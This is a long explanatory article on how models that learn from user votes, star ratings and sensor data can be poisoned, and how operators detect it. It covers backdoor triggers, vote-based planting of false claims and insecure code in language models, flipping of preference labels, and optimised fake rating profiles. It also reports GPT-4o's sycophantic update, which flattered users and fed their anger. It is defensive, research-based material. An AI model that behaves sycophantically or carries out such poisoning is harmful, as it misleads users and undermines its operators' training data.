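# Untrusted user feedback, ratings and sensor data in machine learning: how they can be poisoned and how manipulation is detected

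## How outside data reaches a model and why it is hard to verify

Data poisoning means deliberately manipulating training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The risk arises wherever a model learns from people or devices outside its builders' control. A spam filter may learn from users' reports, an online shop from star ratings, a language model from web pages and readers' judgements of its answers, and a health service from wristband readings. The subject began in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter.

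Model builders would ideally collect and label all their data in a controlled setting. Many organisations cannot afford to, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues pointed out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), so they get data from the internet or outside vendors.

### Records, features and labels

Most of the models in question learn from examples with known answers, a method known as supervised learning. Each example is a record, one row of a data table. It holds a feature vector, which is the list of values that describe the case, and usually a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict. For a spam filter the features might be the words of a message, and the label "spam" or "not spam". During training, an algorithm searches among many candidate models for the one that disagrees with the labels least often. For a candidate h and m records, each with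 a feature vector x and a label y, the quantity to minimise is

(1/m) · Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

the share of rows on which prediction and label differ. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a textbook chapter, calls it the empirical disagreement rate. Nothing in the sum depends on who supplied a row, so a made-up row weighs as much as a true one.

Operators often retrain a model after release, adding records collected while it was in use. Software that detects attacks on industrial plants is a typical case, because a plant's signals drift over time and operators refresh the detector with recent readings. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during the collection period. The detector then learns to treat those signals as normal and misses a real attack later. In their taxonomy, they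 also describe poisoning as difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, and the few real incidents they list all involved systems that updated continuously. One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and lasted less than a day.

An invented example brings these terms together. A home-monitoring service predicts which patients need a call from a nurse. Each time it raises an alert, it stores one record:

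| Value | Source | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Wristband | 96 beats per minute |
| Step count, previous day | Wristband | 1,140 |
| Room temperature | Home air sensor | 29 °C |
| Symptom comment | Patient | "Dizzy since this morning" |
| Star rating of the last alert | Patient | 2 of 5 |
| Blood potassium | Clinic laboratory | 3.4 mmol/l |
| Label: was this alert useful? | Patient | Yes |

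A source is the person, account, device or organisation that supplied a value, and this record has four sources. The patient is unusual in supplying both the label and two of the six features. The label is also only a proxy, because the service wants to know whether the patient needed a call but records whether the patient found the alert useful. These can differ even without an attacker, since someone in real danger may still resent a call at three in the morning and rate the alert as not useful.

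### Poisoning and the contamination rate

An attacker can poison such a table by inserting records or altering existing ones. Deleting true records would also work, but researchers have hardly studied it, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025). The review distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure.

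*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who control only labels, only features, or both. In the invented service, a patient who lies about usefulness corrupts a label, while someone who hacks the wristband software corrupts features and leaves the label correct. Attacks that leave a correct-looking label are called clean-label attacks. *SAGE* (2026) rates them as stealthier because an inspector who compares each record with its label finds no contradiction. For wearables, *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) describes both attackers who add false records and attackers who change labels in data used to recognise a wearer's activity.

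The usual measure of an attack's size is the contamination rate, the share of records that the attacker has manipulated. If the attacker adds p false records to n sound ones, the rate is p/(n + p). To reach a rate η, the attacker must add nη/(1 − η) records. For example, reaching 20 per cent in a table that starts with 10,000 sound rows takes 2,500 false ones. The measure is harder to apply under cellwise contamination, where single values are false inside otherwise sound records, because a small share of false values can affect a large share of the records.

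### Manipulation and ordinary error

Every such table contains mistakes even without an attack, because patients press the wrong button and wristbands slip. Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the target records are selected. With noise, the records open to corruption are random, whereas a poisoner chooses which records to corrupt, up to a limit.

Deliberate errors can do much more damage than the same number of random ones. Suppose the invented service holds 10,000 records. In 1,500 of them the patient's heart rate is high, and 80 per cent of those patients truly found the alert useful, compared with 20 per cent of the other 8,500. If one patient in ten presses the wrong button at random, about 1,000 labels are wrong and the recorded shares become 74 and 26 per cent. A model still learns that alerts are more useful when the heart rate is high. An attacker with 1,000 false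 labels would use them all on the 1,200 patients with a high heart rate who found the alert useful. Only 200 of the 1,500 records, or 13 per cent, would then be labelled useful, compared with 20 per cent of the others, so the model would learn that alerts are less useful when the heart rate is high.

The first half of this example holds generally. If chance flips each label with probability η, a model with true error rate R disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η + (1 − 2η)R. As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a better model still scores better than a worse one, though training needs more data because of the noise.

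The tolerable rate is far lower against an attacker who can rewrite whole records. Kearns and Li gave the classic bound in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Suppose the model's error must stay below ε, and two possible labelling rules agree on common cases but disagree on a rare kind that makes up a share ε of all cases. The attacker replaces records at rate η, each time with a rare case that has the wrong label. Rare cases then appear with the right label at rate (1 − η)ε and with the wrong one at rate η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). At or above that rate, the attacker can make the data look identical whichever rule is true, so more such data cannot help. For a permitted error of 5 per cent, the limit is about 4.8 per cent of records.

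In that proof, chance decides which records the attacker may replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares that attacker with a stronger one who sees the entire data set before choosing which records to corrupt. For learners that output a fixed rule, the stronger attacker raises the lowest achievable error at contamination rate η from η/(1 − η) to 2η, so 5 per cent contamination can force an error of 10 per cent instead of 5.3. These are worst cases over all possible data, and the error on real data may be lower.

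*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) shows the same contrast in milder form. Khan and Abusaqer trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and on 8,000 images of clothing. When they gave 20 per cent of the records random wrong labels, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on either set. Logistic regression, a simpler method, lost 7 points on the digits and 5 on the clothing. They then stamped a small white square on some images and gave all of these the same false label. With 5 per cent of the training records marked, the classifiers assigned 97 to 100 per cent of marked test images to the attacker's class, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 points. Both experiments altered randomly chosen images, but in the second,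 all the false records pushed the classifiers towards the same class. The results are not fully comparable, because one is overall accuracy and the other is success on marked images. The second attack also requires the attacker to be able to mark images after the model is released.

Ordinary errors do not always average out. A faulty batch of wristbands that reads ten beats too low pushes every affected record in the same direction, and collecting more readings from that batch will not correct it. A systematic fault and a deliberate attack can therefore look the same in the data. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) treats random flips and human labelling mistakes as a special case in which the adversary has no strategy. On that view, a defence that holds against every permitted adversary also covers honest mistakes, but success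 against random mistakes is little evidence that a defence will hold against an attacker.

### What a recipient can check

The operator of a service that receives a value can ask who sent it, whether the sender reported it honestly, and whether it is accurate. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

| Contribution | Who sent it? | Honestly reported? | Matches the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
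| Feedback click | The account is known, the person often not | No direct check | Only if the click makes a claim that others can inspect |
| Star rating | The account, sometimes with proof of purchase | No direct check | An opinion has no true value |
| Written comment | The account | Sometimes, through contradictions with other records | Factual claims yes, feelings no |
| Sensor reading | The device, if it signs its messages | Partly, if someone can inspect its software | Yes, with a second instrument in the same place |

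An account does not reliably identify a person, because one person can own many accounts. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent contributors. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that, in computer networks without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A system could require each newcomer to prove some effort, for instance by solving a computational puzzle. Even if everyone has to solve the puzzle at the same moment, someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ρ identities. If newcomers take the test at different times, as they would on a sign-up page, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each identity, and the number of identities has no limit. The invented service can prevent this more easily than a web shop if the clinic enrols each patient in person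 and hands over the wristband, because the clinic then acts as the central authority.

Even a genuine device can deliver a false value. An air sensor with a valid signature and untouched software will report 29 °C in a 21 °C room if it stands next to a radiator. A wristband worn by its owner's grandson measures his heart rate correctly, but the reading is attributed to the owner. Provenance, meaning information about where a value came from and what happened to it on the way, helps identify the sender and expose tampering in transit, but it does not show that a reading is true. The service needs a second measurement to check that, which it can at least get for temperature or heart rate.

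An opinion can't be checked against a measurement. If a patient gives an alert two stars, other patients' ratings can show that the score is unusual, but not whether the patient sincerely disagrees or was paid to lie. A service can check whether the patient really received an alert, but little else. The label in the invented service is itself an opinion, and the model is trained to reproduce it. Using a language model as the judge does not remove the problem. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists inaccurate labels from such automated judges among the pitfalls of current research, along with the difficulty of ensuring quality on platforms such as GitHub and Reddit, where anyone can upload material anonymously.

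### What attackers want and what limits them

Some attackers want to do general damage. A rival of the monitoring service could try to make its predictions so poor that nurses stop trusting them. Operators notice this kind of attack most easily because overall accuracy drops. Other attackers want one particular error, such as no more calls to a certain patient, or errors for one group, such as patients with very low step counts, while everything else works as before. The white square in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment is a backdoor, a hidden mark that causes the error whenever it appears.

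Attackers may also have commercial motives. A wristband maker could praise every alert that came from its own devices, so that the model favours them. Cinà and colleagues describe a company that instead harms a competitor, by sending out spam containing the competitor's name until mail filters associate the name with spam and discard the competitor's genuine offers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers an attacker who wants a future language model to give its users chosen claims or recommendations. This attacker has only the access of an ordinary web user and does not know which pages the model's builders will collect.

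How far an attacker gets depends first on how many accounts, devices or pages they can control. This control can be cheap. *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. In a set of 400 million images, that is 40,000. With sensors, the first device may be hard to break into and the rest easy, because, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue, plants and households buy from a handful of suppliers and their devices share the same weaknesses. Success also depends on more than the share of the data an attacker controls. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 tampered documents, a negligible fraction of the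 training data, were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model.

Attackers are also limited by what they know about the model and its training data. Flipping labels requires no such knowledge, but it may take a large percentage of the records to do general damage. Attackers who know both can calculate which few false records would do the most harm, though this takes a lot of computation for large modern models. Those who don't can often train a substitute model on similar data and design false records against it. Cinà and colleagues report that the effect often carries over to the target model.

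An operator who notices the attack may also throw away the whole data set, leaving the attacker with nothing. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that a sensible attacker with easy access to many devices will prefer many slightly false records to a few wildly false ones. In the invented service, that would mean several hundred wristbands that each read four beats too low, an error too small for a nurse to notice in any single record.

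## User feedback: spam reports and thumbs-up buttons as training data

An attacker needs only an account to submit false feedback clicks, whereas falsifying wristband readings requires tampering with the wristband or its software. Email services met this problem early because their users label messages every day. When someone marks an email as spam or moves one out of the spam folder, the service can use that label to train the next version of its filter.

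### Spam reports

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described how advanced groups of spammers reported huge amounts of spam in Gmail as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Spammers ran at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, did not report whether any of them changed what the filter let through.

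Suppose 1,000 recipients report an advertisement as spam, and the sender uses 3,000 accounts to mark it as wanted. A filter trained on the raw counts would learn that three in four recipients wanted the advertisement. The researchers who poisoned the SpamBayes filter in 2008 wrote unusual emails, but this sender only needs to submit false labels.

Bursztein reported that some attackers used feedback to get legitimate content treated as abusive, either to hurt a competitor or for revenge. He advised services never to let feedback trigger a penalty directly, but to first judge whether it is authentic and then combine it with other evidence.

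### How votes train a language model

Chatbots collect similar feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. Developers can use these ratings for preference tuning, which trains a language model on people's judgements of answers. Preference tuning comes after the model has learned from a large body of text and, usually, from examples of good answers.

In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model that gives each answer a score. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the reward model assumes that people prefer y to another answer z with probability

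σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The language model then writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely while penalising the model for moving too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Each record holds a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that someone preferred and the answer y⁻ that they rejected. Training minimises the average over all records of

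−log σ(β[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]), where r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before tuning. So r is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The positive number β sets how much a given change counts, and log is the natural logarithm.

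Suppose β is 0.1. At the start, the model is identical to its copy, both values of r are 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The formula has no term for who voted. If a false vote swapped the two answers, the same change would raise the loss to 0.765, so training would push the model the opposite way.

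Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, not a pair. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) fits this case because each record needs only one answer and one vote. Training makes upvoted answers more probable and downvoted ones less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model. It measures each change against the model's overall drift from that copy, and a record has less effect once the model has moved far in the direction of the vote.

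In a commercial product, a click may influence training less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company logs conversations and trains small models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a "love" emoji or a further message within ten minutes. For each prompt sampled from the logs, a language model writes several answers. A scoring model picks the best answer, which becomes a training example for the next version if its score is high enough.

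Nie and colleagues at Meta tried five such user signals and kept two to help select answers: predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message. Trained annotators' comparisons remained the main source of reward because the user signals were still noisy after extensive filtering. Since the model learns from predicted reactions, a false thumbs-up can affect it only by first shifting a predictor trained on many other users' reactions. That should weaken an attack by a few accounts, but the researchers were trying to improve engagement and did not test one.

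### An attacker who can only write prompts and vote

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could plant a false claim in a model by voting on its answers. The attacker chooses the prompts and the votes, but the model writes all the answers. Because the model rarely produces the attacker's claim unprompted, the attacker usually has no answer containing it to upvote.

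The attack gets round this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then votes the false answer up and the true one down. Roughly even odds help the attacker because the false answer appears often enough to collect votes, while the model's output is still uncertain enough for a vote to change it. GPT-5, a commercial model that Hillel and colleagues used only to check this step, gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time. At that rate, collecting 100 false answers would take about 230 attempts.

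Hillel and colleagues tested whether votes collected in such an artificial exchange would affect a model's answers to plain questions. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size. In the standard set-up, they retrained the model with KTO on 2,000 items, of which 10 per cent were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of preference data. They simulated the attacker's logs rather than collecting votes through a live product.

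| False content | Poisoned items | Kind of test | False or insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51%, up from 5% |
| Invented animal, with the plain question added to the attacker's prompt | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 65%, up from 5% |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81%, up from 34% |
| Fake financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean items | Multiple choice | 73%, up from 34% |
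| Insecure program code | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure program code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented facts, preliminary run | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

For comparison, an attacker who could insert records directly into the training set got the model to choose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice tests. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in any of these experiments, so an operator who watched only such scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

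The financial-news results suggest that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share. A hundred had a statistically significant effect, and adding 10,000 clean items did not remove it. Hillel and colleagues suspect this is because the poisoned items all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does little to counteract them. The joint study of 250 tampered documents in pretraining also supports this view of numbers over share. However, 10,000 clean items is few compared with the feedback a large chatbot collects, and the 73 per cent should be compared with the rate without any poisoning, when the model already chose the fake news a third of the time.

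The poisoning was much less effective on open-ended questions, which are mostly what ordinary users ask. When the researchers asked about the invented animal or the financial news without offering two statements to choose from, the model went back to its earlier answers. This held in tests with up to 5,000 items, even when 40 per cent of them were poisoned. With 10,000 items, half had to be poisoned before 16 per cent of answers contained the false content.

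Insecure code was the exception. The attacker promoted a setting that turns off the check of a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. The 53 per cent in the multiple-choice test is barely above chance, but the insecure setting appeared in 60 per cent of the programs the model wrote freely. The model could already write both versions, so the votes only had to make the insecure one more likely. An attacker may therefore find it easier to make a model favour one known product or habit over another than to make it treat an invented animal as real.

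Switching from KTO to DPO also weakened the attack. With DPO, the false claim about the animal appeared in 11 per cent of multiple-choice tests, measured relative to the untuned model, and in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. DPO therefore does not prevent the attack, but the attack had a far smaller effect in this test. Hillel and colleagues call the result comparable to the KTO result and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the loss function, which is a broader conclusion than these numbers support. None of the experiments included the filters a commercial provider might apply before training.

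Real logs include positive feedback on harmful answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) documents a user who praised a model's answers after getting it to break its own safety rules. The user may simply have been pleased, but if a developer trained on such praise, the model would learn to break its rules more readily.

### When honest votes mislead

Genuine user feedback helped make an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April, flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI softened the behaviour with new standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

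OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Giving votes more weight can favor flattery even if nobody tampers with them. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes carry a fifth of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they carry two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

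How much of the real effect came from the votes is unknown, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part.

The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. These user trials measure thumbs votes, among other things, so a bias in the votes could affect both the training and the check on it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

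*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in users' votes on conversations with another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. Users tended to rate conversations favourably when the conversations risked weakening their control over their own beliefs or decisions. They voted on whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, a developer who trained on these votes without correction could reward responses that carry this risk.

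A system that looks for fake accounts or coordinated voting would have found nothing in this episode, because real people were giving their real opinions. An attacker who wanted to make a model more flattering could also hide among the millions of honest users who already vote for flattering answers.

### How many votes an attacker has to flip

Theorists have begun to calculate how many false preferences it takes to move a model to a chosen target. They mostly study an attacker who, unlike the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, cannot add records but can reverse the labels on existing comparisons, as a dishonest annotator could.

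Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of a single reversed label under DPO. They assume a simplified language model that describes each answer by a fixed list of features and scores it by a weighted sum of them. For one comparison, let u be the r value of the first answer minus that of the second, and let o be +1 if the label favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. The loss is −log σ(oβu), and its slope with respect to u is

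−oβσ(−oβu).

Reversing the label turns o into −o, so the slope becomes +oβσ(oβu). The difference between the two slopes is

oβ[σ(oβu) + σ(−oβu)] = oβ,

because σ(t) + σ(−t) is always 1. The u has dropped out. A reversed label therefore changes the pull of a comparison on the model by a fixed amount, regardless of what the model has learned so far. Across all the features, that change is an arrow with a fixed length and direction, equal to oβ times the difference between the two answers' features.

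The attacker must now choose which labels to reverse, much like choosing coins from a fixed set to make an exact sum. At the model the attacker wants, the honest data exert a total pull g back towards the honest result, and the arrows of the reversed labels must add up to cancel it. Finding the smallest such set of labels is computationally hard in general, but a lower limit on its size is easy to calculate. Yang and colleagues assume features of length at most 1, so no arrow is longer than 2β, and the attacker needs at least |g|/(2β) reversals. With β at 0.1 and a pull of length 10, the attacker needs at least 50 reversals.

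The same reasoning can yield a robustness certificate, a proof that an outcome cannot change unless an attacker manipulates more than a stated number of inputs. If ‖V‖ measures how strongly the arrows can add up along a single direction, then no choice of K reversals can produce the target exactly when |g| is greater than √K · ‖V‖. The model is harder to attack when the arrows are short and point in many different directions than when the data set is full of similar comparisons. The certificate rules out only one specified target, so an attacker may still be able to do harm with another.

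Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 50 comparisons from a public data set. They built the attacker's target by reversing seven of the comparisons, and both methods found all seven. The retrained model ended up about 19 times as far from the honest model as from the attacker's target. Because the target was built from a known set of reversals, the test shows that the search can work but not how often real data allow such an attack.

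Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied how few preference labels an attacker needs to flip. Their method starts from an existing attack and looks for a smaller set of flips that should produce the same reward model. Such a set often exists because a data set can contain far more comparisons than the reward model has features, so many different patterns of false labels have the same effect. Attacking a reward model with more features generally requires more flips.

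They tested this on an attack that reverses 5 per cent of the labels to make a model's answers longer. On a set of 160,800 comparisons, the attack needs about 8,000 reversals, and the method cut that number by 20 to 30 per cent. On a set of 73,907, it cut the number by 8 to 13 per cent. It made no difference on a small set with more features than training comparisons. Part of the reduction on the largest set also made the attack less effective. For one model, the original attack made answers 55 per cent longer, while the version with fewer reversals made them only 27 per cent longer.

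Both studies assume that the attacker can see the whole data set. An ordinary chatbot user does not have that access, so the studies' limits are most relevant to a hired annotator or someone who has broken into the data store.

The theory also seems to conflict with *LLM Hypnosis* on whether more honest data helps. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original data set. But Hillel and colleagues found that 100 false items still worked among 10,000 clean ones. The results probably differ because the proof concerns an attacker who wants to force the whole model to a chosen target, and honest votes on every subject make that harder. An attacker who wants to insert a single false claim has few honest votes to outweigh if hardly any concern the same subject. In that case, collecting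 more feedback of the usual kind would offer little protection, but collecting trustworthy answers on the affected subject might.

### Monitoring the feedback and the retrained model

The simplest defence is to limit how much any one account can contribute. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user, or giving a user's reports less weight as they submit more, so that a small group cannot supply a large part of the training data. With a cap of five votes per account, an attacker who needs 100 votes would have to use 20 accounts. This is not a large obstacle, because criminals sell accounts and internet addresses in bulk. Bursztein names usage limits like these as a major reason for this trade.

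Operators can also look for patterns across accounts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each feedback event with its submission rate and the account's standing. An alarm would be raised when votes arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, which suggests a script, or when feedback from one group of users shifts suddenly, such as a fivefold rise in top ratings for one tool from a single region. This position paper reports no tests of these alarms, so their rates of missed attacks and false alarms are unknown. A popular new feature can also cause a burst of honest votes, and an attacker can vote at irregular times from several countries to avoid these alarms.

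Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking whether answers with low safety scores receive unusually high rewards. Because this check does not depend on who voted or why, it could in principle catch both honest and dishonest votes for harmful answers, provided that the safety score actually measures safety.

Manipulation that gets past these checks may still show in the retrained model. Bursztein advises comparing each new version with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring it to pass a curated set of examples with known answers before release. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky tested such a comparison on its own product DeepQuarantine, which holds back suspicious emails for a second scan. DeepQuarantine learns from the technical headers of emails, with the verdicts of Kaspersky's spam filter as labels. It uses no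 user votes, but an outsider can still create false labels by sending obvious spam with headers that imitate a chosen company's.

Kaspersky's engineers added such headers to the training data in amounts from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Above 5 per cent, the model strongly tended to quarantine the company's genuine emails. Yet the two standard quality measures, precision (the share of the model's spam verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of spam that it caught), barely changed. One reason is that the test data contained the same proportion of false labels, so a model that had learned them was scored as correct.

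Five per cent of 100 million training emails is 5 million, which monitoring would probably detect. The engineers then added a backdoor, a time stamp that matched the new model's release date, which reduced the share needed to 0.1 per cent, or 100,000 emails.

To detect the attack, the engineers compared the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate emails. Ordinary statistical tests found significant differences even between two clean models when samples were large, and often missed the few emails that mattered when samples were small. The engineers instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores would have to move to turn one model's distribution into the other's. They learned its normal range from clean models trained at different times. This method flagged the poisoned models except when the time stamp lay a year in the future. In that case, the new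 model behaved normally in every test, and a trial on live traffic would not have revealed the attack either.

Securelist points out that the curated test set goes out of date as email changes. It also has to be cleaner than the training data, because noisy labels can hide a real improvement or decline in a model. Nie and colleagues tested models that predict which of two chatbot answers people find more engaging. When they tested on labels from a single annotator, training seemed to bring almost no improvement. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, the same kind of model improved by about four percentage points.

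Some of what providers do with feedback before training is public. Meta removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, thins out near-identical prompts to avoid redundancy, and limits each AI character to 3 per cent of the sample. The thinning might also remove some of the repetitive requests in an attack like that of Hillel and colleagues. The 3 per cent cap applies to each character, so an attacker could still spread false votes over many of them.

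Meta also watches for disagreement between two reward models, one trained on user traffic and the other on internal conversations. When it compared the twelfth version of its chat model with an older one, the user-traffic reward model scored the new model's answers higher 70.7 per cent of the time, and the internal one only 43.7 per cent. A live trial then showed almost no gain in how many people used the characters and a 2.9 per cent fall in how much they used them. Meta attributed this to over-optimisation and now aims to keep such win rates below 65 per cent. The comparison might also expose manipulated user data, as long as the attacker has no access to the internal conversations.

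OpenAI confirmed in its two posts on sycophancy that it used thumbs votes in training GPT-4o, but it did not describe how it screened the votes for manipulation. Bursztein's advice on caps came from experience with Gmail, but he did not disclose which limits Gmail applied.

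## Consumer ratings, written reviews and comments

An attacker usually needs only an account to post a false star rating, just as with votes on a chatbot's answers. The commercial motive is stronger for star ratings because they help sell products. Shops and streaming services show customers each item's average rating and use the individual ratings to train recommenders, the models that choose which items each customer sees.

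### How fake ratings move an average

Suppose an item has n genuine ratings that average m. Adding p fake five-star ratings raises the average by

p(5 − m)/(n + p).

If an item has 20 genuine ratings averaging 3.0, five fake five-star ratings raise its average to 3.4. The same five ratings would raise an item with 2,000 genuine ratings and the same average only to about 3.005, which a shop that shows one decimal place would still display as 3.0. Its seller would need 500 fake five-star ratings to reach 3.4. In both cases, fake ratings must make up 20 per cent of the total, so new products need the fewest to promote. They are also the easiest for a competitor to damage, since five one-star ratings would pull the first item down to 2.6.

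### How a recommender learns from ratings

A recommender's training data form a table with one row per user and one column per item. Most cells are empty because people rate only a tiny part of a large catalogue. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public Amazon dataset with 172,066 interactions between 21,965 users and 20,679 books, so only about one cell in 2,600 is filled. The recommender predicts the missing entries from what other users did, an approach called collaborative filtering.

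One standard method, matrix factorisation, gives every user i a short list of numbers uᵢ and every item j a list vⱼ of the same length. The numbers may come to represent tastes, such as a liking for thrillers, though nobody assigns them a meaning. To predict a rating, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, written uᵢ·vⱼ. Training looks for the lists that minimise

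Σ (rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ(Σ ‖uᵢ‖² + Σ ‖vⱼ‖²).

The first sum runs over the cells that contain a rating rᵢⱼ and penalises wrong predictions. The second part penalises large numbers in the lists, which keeps the model from fitting a handful of ratings too closely. The positive number λ sets how strong this penalty is.

A fake profile adds a row to the table. It leaves every genuine rating as it was, but all users share the item lists, so a fake rating that changes vⱼ changes the prediction for everybody. To see how, suppose each list holds a single number and the users' numbers stay fixed. The best value for an item is then

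v = Σ rᵢuᵢ / (λ + Σ uᵢ²),

where both sums run over the users who rated it.

In this example, λ = 1 and ratings are measured from the middle of the scale, so three stars count as 0 and five as +2. Thriller fans have u = +1, and people who dislike thrillers have u = −1. Four fans have given a new novel three stars each, so v = 0 and the model predicts three stars for everyone. An attacker then creates two accounts, rates famous thrillers highly so that both accounts also have u = +1, and gives the novel five stars from each. This raises v to 4/(1 + 6), or about 0.57. The predicted rating rises to about 3.6 stars for every real fan and falls to about 2.4 for people who dislike thrillers. The attacker can therefore choose which readers get a higher prediction by choosing how the fake accounts rate other books.

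### From random to optimised profiles

The first attacks in the research literature used simple recipes to fill in these other ratings. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) names two early ones, the random attack and the average attack. In a random attack, each fake account gives the target the highest score and rates an arbitrary selection of other items with scores scattered around the overall mean. In an average attack, each fake account gives the other items scores close to their own averages. These accounts blend in better, but the attacker has to know the averages. Later recipes added ratings of bestsellers so that each fake account would resemble as many real users as possible.

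Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, calculated the fake ratings instead of following a fixed recipe. Their attacker starts with random fake ratings and trains the recommender on real and fake data together. The attacker then works out how a small change in each fake rating would affect the goal, adjusts the ratings and repeats. The goal can be to make predictions worse in general, to promote one item, or to promote an item while disturbing all other predictions as little as possible, so that the attack leaves few traces.

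The experiments used MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 users. The optimised profiles did more damage than random ones. The most damaging version picked the films to rate at random, so a standard statistical test could distinguish its choices from those of real users, who favour popular films. A second version kept the fake ratings close to the mean and spread of the real ones. This did less damage, but the test no longer found a difference. In both versions the attacker knew the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings, which few outsiders do.

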